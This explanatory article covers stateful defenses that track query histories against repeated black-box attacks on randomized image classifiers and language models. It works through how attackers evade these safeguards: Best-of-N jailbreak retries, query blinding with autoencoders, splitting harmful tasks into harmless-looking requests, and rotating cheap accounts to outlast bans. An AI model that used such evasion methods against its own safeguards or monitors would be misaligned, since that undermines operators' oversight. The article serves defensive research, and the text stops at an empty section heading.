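# Query-history defenses against repeated attacks on randomized AI models

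## What is a query-history defense, and which attacks is it meant to stop?

A query-history defense protects an AI model that people use over the internet. It records earlier queries and uses them, together with the current query, to decide whether the model should answer. Computer scientists also call it a stateful defense, because the record is a "state" that changes with each query. A stateless defense keeps no such record and checks each query on its own, so a question gets the same scrutiny however many times it is repeated.

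The query history matters because some attacks consist of hundreds or thousands of queries, none of which looks suspicious alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it keeps prompts to its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests". Models that answer with some randomness are an obvious target, since repeating a query may produce a different answer.

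### Black-box attacks and randomized models

An attacker has black-box access when they can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but cannot look inside it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives the example of Google's Cloud Vision service, where a customer uploads a picture and receives a label. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

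An attacker targeting an image classifier usually wants an adversarial example, an image with a small, deliberate change that makes the classifier get it wrong. For example, the classifier might label a photograph of a dog as some other object after changes too slight to matter to a person. Formally, if *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one and *f* the classifier, the distance between *x* and *x′* must stay below a small bound ε while *f(x)* and *f(x′)* differ. An attacker targeting a language model more often wants a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the developer's restrictions on what the model may produce. A user might recast a refused request as role-play and get an answer.

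A randomized model is one whose answer to the same input varies by chance. In image classification, *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes a service that adds a little random noise to each query before classifying it. This makes it harder for an attacker to learn from the difference between the answers to two nearly equal images. Language models vary because they usually pick their words by sampling from a probability distribution, so one prompt can bring a refusal now and an answer a minute later. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) therefore warns that a single answer can give a misleading impression of safety.

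### Fifty queries against two defenses

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph of a dog, and sends the classifier 50 versions of the photograph, each a few pixels different from the one before.

A stateless filter checks each of the 50 versions of the dog picture separately. Each looks like an ordinary picture of a dog, so the filter lets the classifier answer. The attacker can then use the 50 answers to work out which changes push the classifier toward a mistake. A more accurate filter would help only a little, because each picture is almost identical to a harmless one.

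A service with a query-history defense stores version 1. When version 2 arrives, the service compares it with the stored queries and finds a near-duplicate. If its rule requires only one close match, it can flag version 2. The detector that Chen and colleagues built in 2019 instead averages the distance to the 50 nearest stored queries, so it cannot flag anything before the 51st, and this attacker would get all 50 answers without being flagged. That loss is small compared with the image attacks known at the time, which took between a thousand and a million queries according to *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020).

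### Three patterns of attack

The simplest attack repeats a query until the model happens to give the answer the attacker wants. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open language model, sending each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, word for word, at the default level of randomness. A common variant, Best-of-N jailbreaking, sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Against a noisy classifier, the attacker can instead average many answers until the noise cancels out. All of these attacks leave many identical or nearly identical queries in the query history, and the order of those queries carries no information.

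Other attackers search step by step, using the answers so far to choose the next query. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, divide the typical image attack into three stages. The attacker first sends several noisy copies of the current image and uses the answers to estimate which direction of change would bring it closer to being misclassified. They then move the image one step in that direction. In some versions, they also move the result toward the boundary where the classifier's label flips. The process then repeats from the new image. The history of such an attack contains successive clusters of queries, each a little further along, which together form a tree of closely related queries. Programs that attack language models search in a similar way, revising a refused prompt in light of the refusal and trying again. Successive prompts resemble each other less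 closely than successive images do, because the wording can change a good deal while the goal stays the same.

Blacklight argues that an image attacker cannot avoid this trace entirely. The finished image has to lie within ε of the original, so at least two of the queries along the way must be close to each other. This argument holds only for attackers who search by querying the service. Someone who prepares an adversarial example on a similar local model sends the finished image once and leaves no history. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose a separate defense to fill it.

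The hardest pattern to spot is the decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a case Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers with thirty targets broke their operation into small jobs that passed for routine defensive security work. The requests in such an attack need not resemble one another, so a search for near-duplicates may find nothing. Any evidence lies in circumstances such as a shared account or close timing, and in the larger task that becomes visible when someone reads the requests together.

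Even that reading is uncertain, because ordinary people ask for the same pieces. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) centers on what can be called matched harmless requests, in which ordinary users ask for the same thing an attacker needs as one part of a harmful task. A better classifier of single requests cannot separate the two groups, because the difference lies in what happens to the answer afterwards, and the text of the request does not contain that information.

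### What the designer has to choose

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a general design for image classifiers. The defense adds three parts to the classifier: a feature extractor that reduces each query to a compact description, a store of past descriptions, and a similarity threshold. The service compares each new query's description with every one in the store, and if any similarity exceeds the threshold, it rejects the query or bans the account. Defenses for language models differ from this design in places, but their designers face the same decisions.

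A query-history defense has to store some record of past queries, and choosing what to store is partly a question of privacy. Chen and colleagues store 256 numbers per image instead of the image, which saves space and means the service doesn't hold its users' pictures. Blacklight stores a fingerprint made of one-way hashes, short codes that are impractical to turn back into the original. Language model companies have tended to keep the text. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, for example, may contain prompts and responses as well as the outputs of its classifiers.

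A query-history defense also can't store queries forever. Blacklight's designers suggest clearing the store every day or two, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep queries for up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. Any limit lets a patient attacker get around the defense by waiting for old queries to be deleted. Chen and colleagues estimated how long this would take if queries were stored for 100 hours. Their best attack triggered the detector 97 times, so an attacker who waited for the store to empty before each flag would need more than a year to make one adversarial image. This estimate favors the attacker because it assumes they know exactly when a flag is coming.

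The choice of unit, meaning whose queries go into one history, probably matters most. A defense can search within one conversation, within one account or across the whole service. Chen and colleagues keep a separate history for each account, Blacklight pools everyone's queries, and Brown and colleagues group related activity from different accounts. A linked group, meaning a set of requests that the service can tell come from one user or account, falls between the account and the whole service. Sun and colleagues explain that an attack can be split across several histories and go undetected if the unit is too narrow, while a unit that is too wide mixes requests from unrelated users, which can look like a coordinated attack.

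A defense also needs a similarity measure, a rule for deciding how close two queries are. It may use the distance between two encodings or the number of hashes that two fingerprints share. The 2024 provenance method also examines the shape of the whole chain of queries, on the assumption that an attacker can keep any two queries just far enough apart to avoid being flagged but cannot hide the pattern of the sequence as easily. Detecting decomposition attacks requires judging whether queries serve a joint purpose, so Brown and colleagues have a language model read several transcripts together.

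Finally, the service has to respond to a match. It can refuse the query, ban the account or pass the case to a reviewer. Blacklight refuses each matching query, on the assumption that a banned attacker will return under another name. Chen and colleagues ban the account, but allow for a random delay before the ban so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered it. NIST lists bans among its recommended responses to misuse of language models, and adds that checking users' identities may make monitoring more effective.

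### Counting errors, successes and accounts

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that a defense wrongly flags, and interpreting it requires knowing what was counted. Chen and colleagues counted queries, and set their threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it. Brown and colleagues counted harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something. Sun and colleagues counted requests, with a ceiling of 1% for matched harmless requests and 0.5% for unrelated traffic. A rate that is low per query can still affect many users. At 0.1% per query, and if errors fall independently, a person who sends 100 harmless queries has nearly a 10% chance of at least one flag, and would lose the account under a rule that bans on the first flag. Real users also tend to send related queries in batches, which could make false flags more likely.

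Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts or attack tasks that reach their goal, so it depends on what is counted and how success is tested. Nguyen and colleagues made 100 tries at each of 50 requests and counted a request as a success if the answer selected from its tries passed the test. Their denominator was therefore 50, although the model had produced 5,000 answers. All 50 requests succeeded when the test only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but half did when a second language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Sun and colleagues count a task as a success only if the attacker obtains every piece of it.

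Success rate can also be a poor measure of a query-history defense. Chen and colleagues ran two standard image attacks against their detector, and both eventually succeeded every time, but the detector made the attacker use more accounts. Each detection closes an account and the attacker has to open another, so the number of detections before the first success is roughly the number of accounts the attack uses up. The Boundary Attack, one of the two, was detected an average of 288 times before it first succeeded.

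The cost of 288 accounts depends on how hard it is to sign up. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports market prices for getting a fake account past a text-message check. Averaged over the year to July 2025, the price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. The 288 accounts would therefore cost about $75 at American prices and about $1,400 at Japanese prices. These prices come from social media and commercial platforms, and they don't cover further hurdles such as a valid payment card. Still, they help explain why some researchers give the measure little weight. The 2024 provenance work assumes that switching accounts costs next to nothing. The Blacklight paper assumes an attacker with many accounts. It reports both the share of attacks detected and the share of an attack's queries that the defense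 catches, because a banned attacker can carry partial progress over to the next account.

### From image classifiers to language model services

Chen and colleagues name PRADA, which searched query histories for attempts to copy a model, as a close forerunner. Their 2019 paper applied the idea to adversarial examples, and Blacklight followed in 2020. By 2023 researchers were attacking the defenses themselves, as Feng and Hooda (2023) did in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. *Query Provenance Analysis* was one of the responses to these attacks.

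In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the approach to language models. DecomposedHarm and TurnGate address harm that builds up over a dialogue, while TwinGate addresses the mixed traffic of a whole service. Brown and colleagues published their monitor for agents in May 2026. That August, *Magnet* (2026) addressed misuse that spans several sessions, and Sun and colleagues published a study of attackers whose accounts a service cannot link.

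Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on June 9, 2026. According to the company's *API and data retention*, the rule covers models including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 unless Anthropic authorizes an exception. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that searches for patterns across interactions without giving the company's staff access to the content. OpenAI's earlier safeguards for zero-retention customers had judged each interaction individually. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two policies as rivals, but they became more similar in September, when Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an option that keeps the history in the customer's own cloud storage and sends any flags to the customer's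 staff.

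## Why does randomness alone give way to repeated queries, and what does limiting them buy?

Randomness can protect a model by making an attack fail on most tries and by making each answer noisy, so that the attacker learns little from it. Repeated queries can defeat both protections, and the number needed for each can be found with simple arithmetic.

### Trying again

Suppose a jailbreak prompt works with probability *p* each time someone sends it, and that the outcome of one try has no bearing on the next. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

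1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 299. A developer who tests the same prompt 20 times has an 82% chance of missing the problem because every try fails.

For small *p*, an attacker needs roughly 3/*p* tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. A safeguard that cuts *p* from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the number of queries needed from about 300 to about 3,000. This helps, but no value of *p* above zero is low enough to stop an attacker whose tries are free and unlimited.

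### Averaging the noise away

Suppose a classifier adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each confidence score it returns, such as 0.80 for "dog". One answer is an unreliable estimate of the true score, but the average of *N* answers has a standard error of 0.1/√*N*, which is about 0.03 for ten answers and 0.01 for 100.

An attacker usually wants to measure the small difference between the scores of two nearly identical pictures, rather than either score alone. If the true difference is 0.01, the attacker needs about 800 answers for each picture before that difference is twice its standard error. Doubling the noise would quadruple that number. Noise can thus force an attacker to make many more queries, but it also makes answers less accurate for ordinary users, who normally get only one.

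Averaging recovers the noisy model's average answer, which may differ from the answer the model would give without noise. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* proves an upper bound on the error of one family of attacks, and part of that bound remains no matter how many answers the attacker averages. That part grows as the defender's noise increases relative to the size of the changes the attacker makes between queries. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the deployed model is the noisy one and the attacker needs to know its average behavior.

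### What a limit per account adds

Suppose the service now keeps a history and bans an account after ten tries at the same thing. With *p* at 1%, one account succeeds 9.6% of the time, and an attacker who wants a 95% chance needs 30 accounts. The attacker still needs about 300 tries in total, but now has to pay for more accounts to make them. At the prices for fake accounts given earlier, 30 accounts would cost about $8 in the United States and about $150 in Japan. If the service only blocked the account until the next day, a patient attacker could make the same number of tries with one account in 30 days.

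An attacker who gets *k* tries per account needs about 3/(*pk*) accounts for a 95% chance of success. Halving either *p* or *k* doubles that number, so the effects of the two kinds of defense multiply. With *p* at 0.1% and ten tries per account, the attacker needs 300 accounts. The limit also forces an attacker who averages answers to use more accounts. Pooling ten answers from each of ten accounts gives the same standard error as 100 answers from one account.

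In practice, *k* depends on how soon the detector flags an attack. Chen and colleagues detected the Boundary Attack 288 times over an average of 14,720 queries, and their other attack 6,377 times over 325,200. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, which is the earliest their detector can flag an attack. The number of accounts was therefore the number of queries divided by 51.

This assumes that the service can identify which tries belong together. It also assumes that the monitor's verdict is reliable, because an attacker can retry against a monitor that misses attacks at random.

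### Noise defenses for image classifiers

Researchers have tested noise defenses mostly against attackers who can see confidence scores. The success rates below are the share of images for which the attacker found an adversarial example within the query budget.

*Random Noise Defense* added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, this reduced one classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 96.6% to 93.6%. The Square attack, which randomly changes part of an image and keeps the change if it moves the score toward a wrong answer, still succeeded on 88% of images within 10,000 queries. The attacker in this test could adapt by averaging answers and making larger changes between queries.

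Later designs avoid the loss of accuracy by distorting the scores without changing the chosen label. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random positive number each time, so the labels keep their ranking but the stated confidence varies. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) replaces randomness with a fixed distortion of the scores that points the attacker in a misleading direction.

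The table shows results for the Square attack on CIFAR-10. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on at least 98% of images in all three studies. The classifiers and attack settings differ between studies, so comparisons are safest within one study.

| Study | Defense | Query budget | Attack success (images) | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Noise Defense* | Input noise, 0.02 | 10,000 | 88% | 3.0 |
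| Dashtbani and colleagues | Input noise, 0.02 | 10,000 | 79% | 3.4 |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | Random scaling, widest range | 10,000 | 43% | 0 |
| Javeri and colleagues | Input noise, 0.01 | 1,000 | 81% | 1.0 |
| Javeri and colleagues | Random scaling, narrower range | 1,000 | 47% | 0 |
| Javeri and colleagues | Fixed distortion | 1,000 | 31% | 0 |

Averaging helps some attacks much more than others. In the 2021 tests, averaging ten answers at a time raised the Square attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 88% within the same 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of photographs, averaging lowered the NES attack's success from 24% to 22%, because spending ten queries on each measurement left it with fewer steps. With ten times the budget, it reached 31%.

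Dashtbani and colleagues found random scaling harder to average away than input noise. Averaging ten answers raised the attacker's success rate from 36% to 43% against the widest random scaling, and from 57% to 74% against input noise of 0.02. In a separate run on 1,000 images, an attacker who averaged 25 answers succeeded on 76% of images against random scaling and 95% against input noise. The two runs used different samples, so their results can't be joined into one curve, but they suggest that much of the protection comes from making the attacker repeat queries.

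When the same researchers raised the query budget from 1,000 to 10,000, the success rate against the widest scaling rose only from 44.5% to 46%. They interpret this as genuine robustness. But the test appears to use the ordinary attack, which does not average. If so, the result shows that this attack stops improving, while an attacker who uses the extra queries differently may still make progress. Dashtbani and colleagues themselves accept that an attacker could remove the randomness with enough repeated queries. They add that so many queries would make the attack easier to detect, which is the best argument for combining randomness with a query history.

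The 2021 figures suggest that combining randomness with query limits could force an attacker to use more accounts. When NES averaged ten answers on CIFAR-10 with the larger budget, its successful attacks took an average of 5,763 queries instead of 1,448. If a detector caught this attack as promptly as it caught the ones Chen and colleagues tried, the attacker would need 113 accounts instead of about 28, at 51 queries per account.

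Randomness and query-history detection can both miss short attacks. Against the widest random scaling, the Square attack still succeeded on 49% of ImageNet images, and these successes took only 14 queries on average. Most would finish before a detector that needs 50 earlier queries could react. Randomness stops many of the long attacks, but query-history detectors are also good at catching those.

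A fixed distortion avoids the averaging problem because repeating a query returns the same answer. When Javeri and colleagues gave an attacker ten repeats per measurement against their defense on ImageNet, the attack succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary attack, because the repeats wasted queries. A service with a query history could get a similar effect by storing its first answer to each query and returning it for every exact repeat, although an attacker could get around this by slightly altering the query.

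Distorting the scores has drawbacks. Random scaling raised the average gap between the classifier's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points at the widest setting. This matters in fields such as medicine, where a doctor may act only on confident answers. The fixed distortion changed the scores more than any of the random defenses in the same comparison and added about 15% to computing time. Neither method does much against an attacker who uses only the label. Label-only attacks typically take thousands of queries, while score-based ones take dozens, so they leave a longer query history.

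### When one try affects the odds of the next

The formula for repeated tries assumes that the tries are independent, but real tries often aren't. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) separates two sources of chance in Best-of-N jailbreaking. Each random alteration of a prompt has its own odds of success, and all answers to that altered prompt share those odds.

Suppose one altered version in ten works 10% of the time and the other nine never work. The average chance per try is still 1%, as before. An attacker who sends 100 different versions once each succeeds 63% of the time, which matches the simple formula. An attacker who picks one version and sends it 100 times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten the chosen version never works. Sending ten versions ten times each succeeds 49% of the time.

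Correlation between tries therefore helps the defender only while the attacker repeats the same query. A rule against exact repeats is the simplest query-history defense to build, but in this example it would push the attacker toward altered queries, which work better. The service would need a similarity measure that also recognizes altered versions.

### Some requests hold out longer than others

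The chance of success also differs between harmful requests. Suppose half the requests in a test succeed on 10% of tries and half on 0.1%. The average is about 5%, and applying the simple formula to that average gives a 99% success rate after 100 tries. The true rate is 55%, because nearly all of the easy half has succeeded but less than a tenth of the hard half has. After 1,000 tries, the true rate is 82%.

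This explains why Hughes and colleagues' *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that average success across many harmful requests rises steadily but slowly with the number of tries, roughly following a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed that each request on its own follows the faster formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The average rises more slowly because a few very resistant requests make up a growing share of the requests that have not yet succeeded. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such resistant group. Every request succeeded against it within the budget, and the average success rate against it rose faster than a power law.

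Limiting tries is most useful where the model already refuses well. With ten tries per account, an attacker with one account succeeds 65% of the time on a request from the easy half, but 1% of the time on a request from the hard half. For a 95% chance of success on the hard request, the attacker would need 300 accounts.

Some requests may never succeed. If a fifth of them have *p* equal to zero, no number of tries will push average success above 80%. But a test can't easily distinguish zero from a small probability. A request with a success probability of almost 3% would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20.

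That uncertainty matters when a developer has to forecast what a persistent attacker could do. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three automated attacks with 159 harmful requests on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and on Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a request as a success if any try produced a harmful answer. One attack, a program trained to rewrite prompts, succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 20 tries, 93% within 50 and 99% within 200. Simple random changes to the text took more tries, reaching 83% at 200 and 93% at 1,000. These percentages may not apply to current models, which are well ahead of both models tested.

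The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, a third attack, which adds machine-generated text to the prompt, did better than random text changes on the first try, but random text changes overtook it by the 15th. By 1,000 tries the third attack had reached only 75%. Testing with one try per request would have made the third attack look like the more dangerous of the two.

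Feng and colleagues also tried to predict success at 1,000 tries from only 100. The obvious method is to estimate *p* separately for each request and apply the simple formula. Its forecasts were off by 12 percentage points on average, mostly because it treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as one that will never succeed. Their own method assumes that the values of *p* across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If *F* is the share of requests that have survived *n* tries, the forecast share that survives *N* tries is

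*F* × (*n*/*N*)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve and is smaller when more requests have odds close to zero. For example, if 20% of requests survive 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 8% should survive 1,000. This method's average error was 1.7 points.

Biroli disputes the underlying power law. His model has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution implies, so the rate at which the survivors fall keeps increasing. He fitted it on up to 100 altered versions per request and found that its predictions held up to 10,000. If he is right, a power law fitted to a short test will make an AI model look safer against a very persistent attacker than it is. His evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments altered the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box attacker cannot do. A check with ordinary text changes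 showed the same structure.

Feng and colleagues report that it took 223, 320 and 484 tries to succeed on 95% of requests in three of the combinations they tested. With a limit of ten tries per account, an attacker would need between 23 and 49 accounts for each request, assuming the service recognized every try as part of the same attack.

### When failures teach the attacker something

None of these estimates cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that revise the prompt after each refusal, and Feng and colleagues treat every attempt as independent. But the image attacks in the table use each answer to adjust the next query, and so do the programs that rewrite refused prompts.

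An attacker who learns even slowly from failures needs far fewer tries. If their chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every failure, they have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within 76 tries, compared with about 3,000 if the chance stayed at 0.1%. At ten tries per account, they need 8 accounts instead of 300, because banning an account doesn't undo what they have learned.

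Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, argue that tests of a defense should assume this kind of opponent. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to adapt image attacks to the responses of the model and its defenses, and these attacks outperformed the standard versions. Such an attacker can also learn from a refusal or a ban, which reveals something about what the service flags as suspicious.

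## How does a detector recognize that two image queries belong to the same attack?

A black-box attacker who learns from earlier answers has to send similar images. Without a copy of the classifier, they can't calculate which changes push a picture toward a wrong label, so they have to estimate this by making small changes and comparing the answers.

Chen and colleagues tested one attack of each main type against a classifier that returns only a label. The NES attack estimates a new slope at every step. It picks a few points around the current image, sends dozens of slightly different copies of each, and treats the share of copies that get the desired label as a confidence score. At the usual settings, each slope estimate takes 200 nearly identical queries.

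The Boundary Attack follows the boundary where the classifier's label changes. To make the classifier label a dog as a cat, it starts from a photograph of a cat and gradually changes it by alternating small steps toward the dog picture with random sideways steps. It keeps only the steps after which the classifier still outputs "cat".

Both attacks depend on small steps, since an attacker learns little about either of two distant images by measuring the slope between them. Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on ImageNet and found that consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen photographs.

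To use this difference, a detector needs a similarity measure that identifies attack images even after the attacker disguises them, without flagging a customer's holiday photographs as an attack.

### Training an encoder to judge similarity

The simplest measure of the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. An attacker can easily evade it. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Adding 0.05 to each makes the picture slightly brighter but moves it by 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8, which is far more than a typical attack step. A slight rotation can have a similar effect.

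Stateful Detection, the 2019 detector, instead uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues took a small network that already classified CIFAR-10 images, replaced its last layer and trained it further on pairs of images. Half the pairs consisted of an image and an altered copy, such as a rotated, shifted or brightened version. The other half consisted of two different images. Training minimized a quantity called the contrastive loss:

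L = ‖*e*ᵢ − *e*ₚ‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*ⱼ − *e*ₙ‖²)

Here *e*ᵢ and *e*ₚ are the encodings of an image and its altered copy, and *e*ⱼ and *e*ₙ are the encodings of two different images. The first part of the loss grows with the distance between the encodings of the image and its copy, so training pulls them together. The second part adds a penalty when the encodings of two different images are closer than a margin *m*. With *m*² set to 10, as in the paper, two different images at a distance of 2 add 6 to the loss, while two at a distance of 4 add nothing. Without the margin, the network could keep lowering the loss by pushing different images farther apart.

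The detector compares each new query's encoding with the *k* nearest in that account's history and flags the query if their average distance from it falls below a threshold. To choose *k*, the researchers calculated, for each value, the threshold that would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they were all sent as queries in random order. A higher threshold is better for the defender because it forces the attacker to keep queries farther apart. The threshold rose steeply until *k* reached about 50 and then leveled off. The researchers chose 50 because a larger *k* would have raised the threshold only slightly while letting the attacker send more queries before the detector could flag any.

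In the experiments, the detector restarted with an empty history after each flag, as if the banned attacker had moved to a new account.

The 0.1% is a design setting and a poor estimate of how often the detector would flag real customers. It was set using unrelated photographs in random order, whereas customers often send related ones. The encoder had also been trained on the photographs used to set it.

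### Disguising the queries

The two standard attacks were not designed to evade the detector, so Chen and colleagues devised query blinding, in which the attacker alters each image before sending it and infers from the answer how the classifier would have labeled the original. This inference is easy with images because small changes, such as slightly brightening a picture of a dog, don't change what the picture shows.

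They tried eight simple alterations with NES. They also trained an autoencoder to change an image as much as possible while keeping its label. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, with queries and detections averaged over successful attacks. The last column shows what a pixel-distance detector would have caught.

| Attack | Success (images) | Queries | Detections with encoder | Detections with pixel distance |
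|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, mild brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| NES, strong brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| NES, autoencoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |
| Boundary, brightness changes | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | not reported |
| Boundary, autoencoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | not reported |

The encoder made little difference against mild changes but a large difference against strong changes and the autoencoder. Brightness changes also made the Boundary Attack itself less effective, because they distorted its estimate of where the boundary lay.

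A raw count of detections mixes up how long an attack took with how well it hid. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, correct for this by dividing the number of detections *D* by the most that were possible in *Q* queries:

σ* = (*k* + 1) × *D* / *Q*

By this measure, the detector flagged NES with brightness changes about as often as it could, just as it had the standard attacks. Against NES with the autoencoder, it made only 37% of the possible detections. The simple alterations were not a very demanding test, because the encoder had learned from the same kinds of alteration but not from the autoencoder's.

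Even so, the attacker would lose 97 accounts for one adversarial image. At the fake-account prices given earlier, they would cost about $25 in the United States and $480 in Japan. If the service kept only each account's last 10,000 queries, an attacker could instead push old queries out of the history by sending unrelated images. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $1,500 in fees at Google's prices at the time, compared with $20 for an attack on an undefended service.

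These results apply only to services that return a label without a confidence score. A classifier's scores change almost linearly over short distances, so an attacker who sees them can estimate one image's score from the scores of images farther away. The researchers found that a version of NES using this idea succeeded against their detector. This gap is serious because many of the attacks that noise defenses are meant to stop rely on scores.

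### Matching fingerprints

Blacklight, which its designers first described in 2020 and published in revised form in 2022, needs no trained encoder. It reduces each image to a fingerprint of 50 hashes, as Li and colleagues explain, in four steps:

1. The system rounds each pixel value coarsely. It adds a secret random number, called a salt, to the value, divides by 50 and drops the remainder. Most tiny changes disappear at this point.
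2. It lays the rows of pixels end to end and cuts the result into overlapping segments, usually 20 values long. Each segment starts one value after the last, so a CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 of them.
3. It applies a one-way hash to each segment, producing a number that looks random but is always the same for the same segment.
4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes and discards the rest.

Keeping the largest hashes works like drawing a random sample, except that two nearly identical images give nearly the same sample. The attacker can't predict which parts of the image the sample will include. If more than 25 of the query's 50 hashes also appear in any one stored fingerprint, Blacklight flags the query.

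In a simplified example, each image has eight pixels, each segment has three values, and the fingerprint keeps the three largest hashes. Two shared hashes count as a match. The example omits the salt and uses invented hashes.

| Image | Pixel values | After rounding | Fingerprint | Shared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 61, 130, 133, 210, 74, 160, 48 | 0 1 2 2 4 1 3 0 | 92, 87, 76 | – |
| B, a slightly altered A | 14, 63, 128, 135, 207, 76, 158, 51 | 0 1 2 2 4 1 3 1 | 92, 87, 60 | 2 |
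| C, an unrelated image | 200, 90, 15, 170, 55, 240, 105, 30 | 4 1 0 3 1 4 2 0 | 95, 81, 66 | 0 |

Every pixel differs between A and B, but after rounding only the last pixel differs, because 48 becomes 0 and 51 becomes 1. This changes only the final segment, from 1 3 0 to 1 3 1. The hash of that segment was one of A's three largest, so B's fingerprint has a different number in its place. The other two hashes still match, and the system flags B. Image C has no segment in common with A.

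In the real system, the chance of a match depends on how many segments two images share. Let *N* be the number of segments in each image, *D* the number that differ, *S* the size of the fingerprint and *T* the number of shared hashes that a match has to exceed. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of a match is at most

Σ C(*N* − *D*, *j*) × C(*D*, *S* − *j*) / C(*N*, *S*), summed over *j* from *T* + 1 to *S*

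where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the probability that more than *T* hashes in a random draw of *S* come from the shared segments. For CIFAR-10 images, the bound works out at about 0.1% when two images share 30% of their segments, 44% when they share half and 99.8% when they share 70%. The match rates that the researchers measured followed the bound closely. The fingerprint therefore separates near-copies from merely similar images quite sharply.

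### How many attack queries Blacklight catches

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with eight attacks on four datasets: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran each attack 1,000 times per dataset, or 500 times on ImageNet, with a limit of 100,000 queries. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within the first eight queries. It caught at least 96.8% of the queries in seven of the attacks. It caught fewer in the eighth, the Boundary Attack, which takes longer to approach its target. Blacklight first flagged this attack after 18 to 42 queries on average, and caught about 64% of its queries on the three smaller datasets and 95% on ImageNet.

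When the service refused every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence for the defense, because all eight attacks succeeded at least 89% of the time without it. On handwritten digits, the label-only version of NES succeeded just 1% of the time even without a defense, so its failure there shows little.

Blacklight's designers also tried to evade it. Without a salt, an attacker who worked out the rounding and segment settings and chose changes accordingly succeeded in up to 25% of attempts. With the salt, no attempts succeeded, even when the attacker knew the other settings. Changes large enough to alter the fingerprints also made the classifier's answers useless for guiding the attack.

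Blacklight did worse when the attacker could change the image more. The argument that two queries must be close together weakens as ε, the largest change allowed, grows. At four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected only 40% of Boundary attacks and 40% of attacks by HSJA, a faster related method. Requiring more than 15 shared hashes instead of more than 25 raised detection of the Boundary Attack to 95%, but it left HSJA at 40% and raised the false-positive rate to 0.74% of queries.

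### Harmless pictures that look alike

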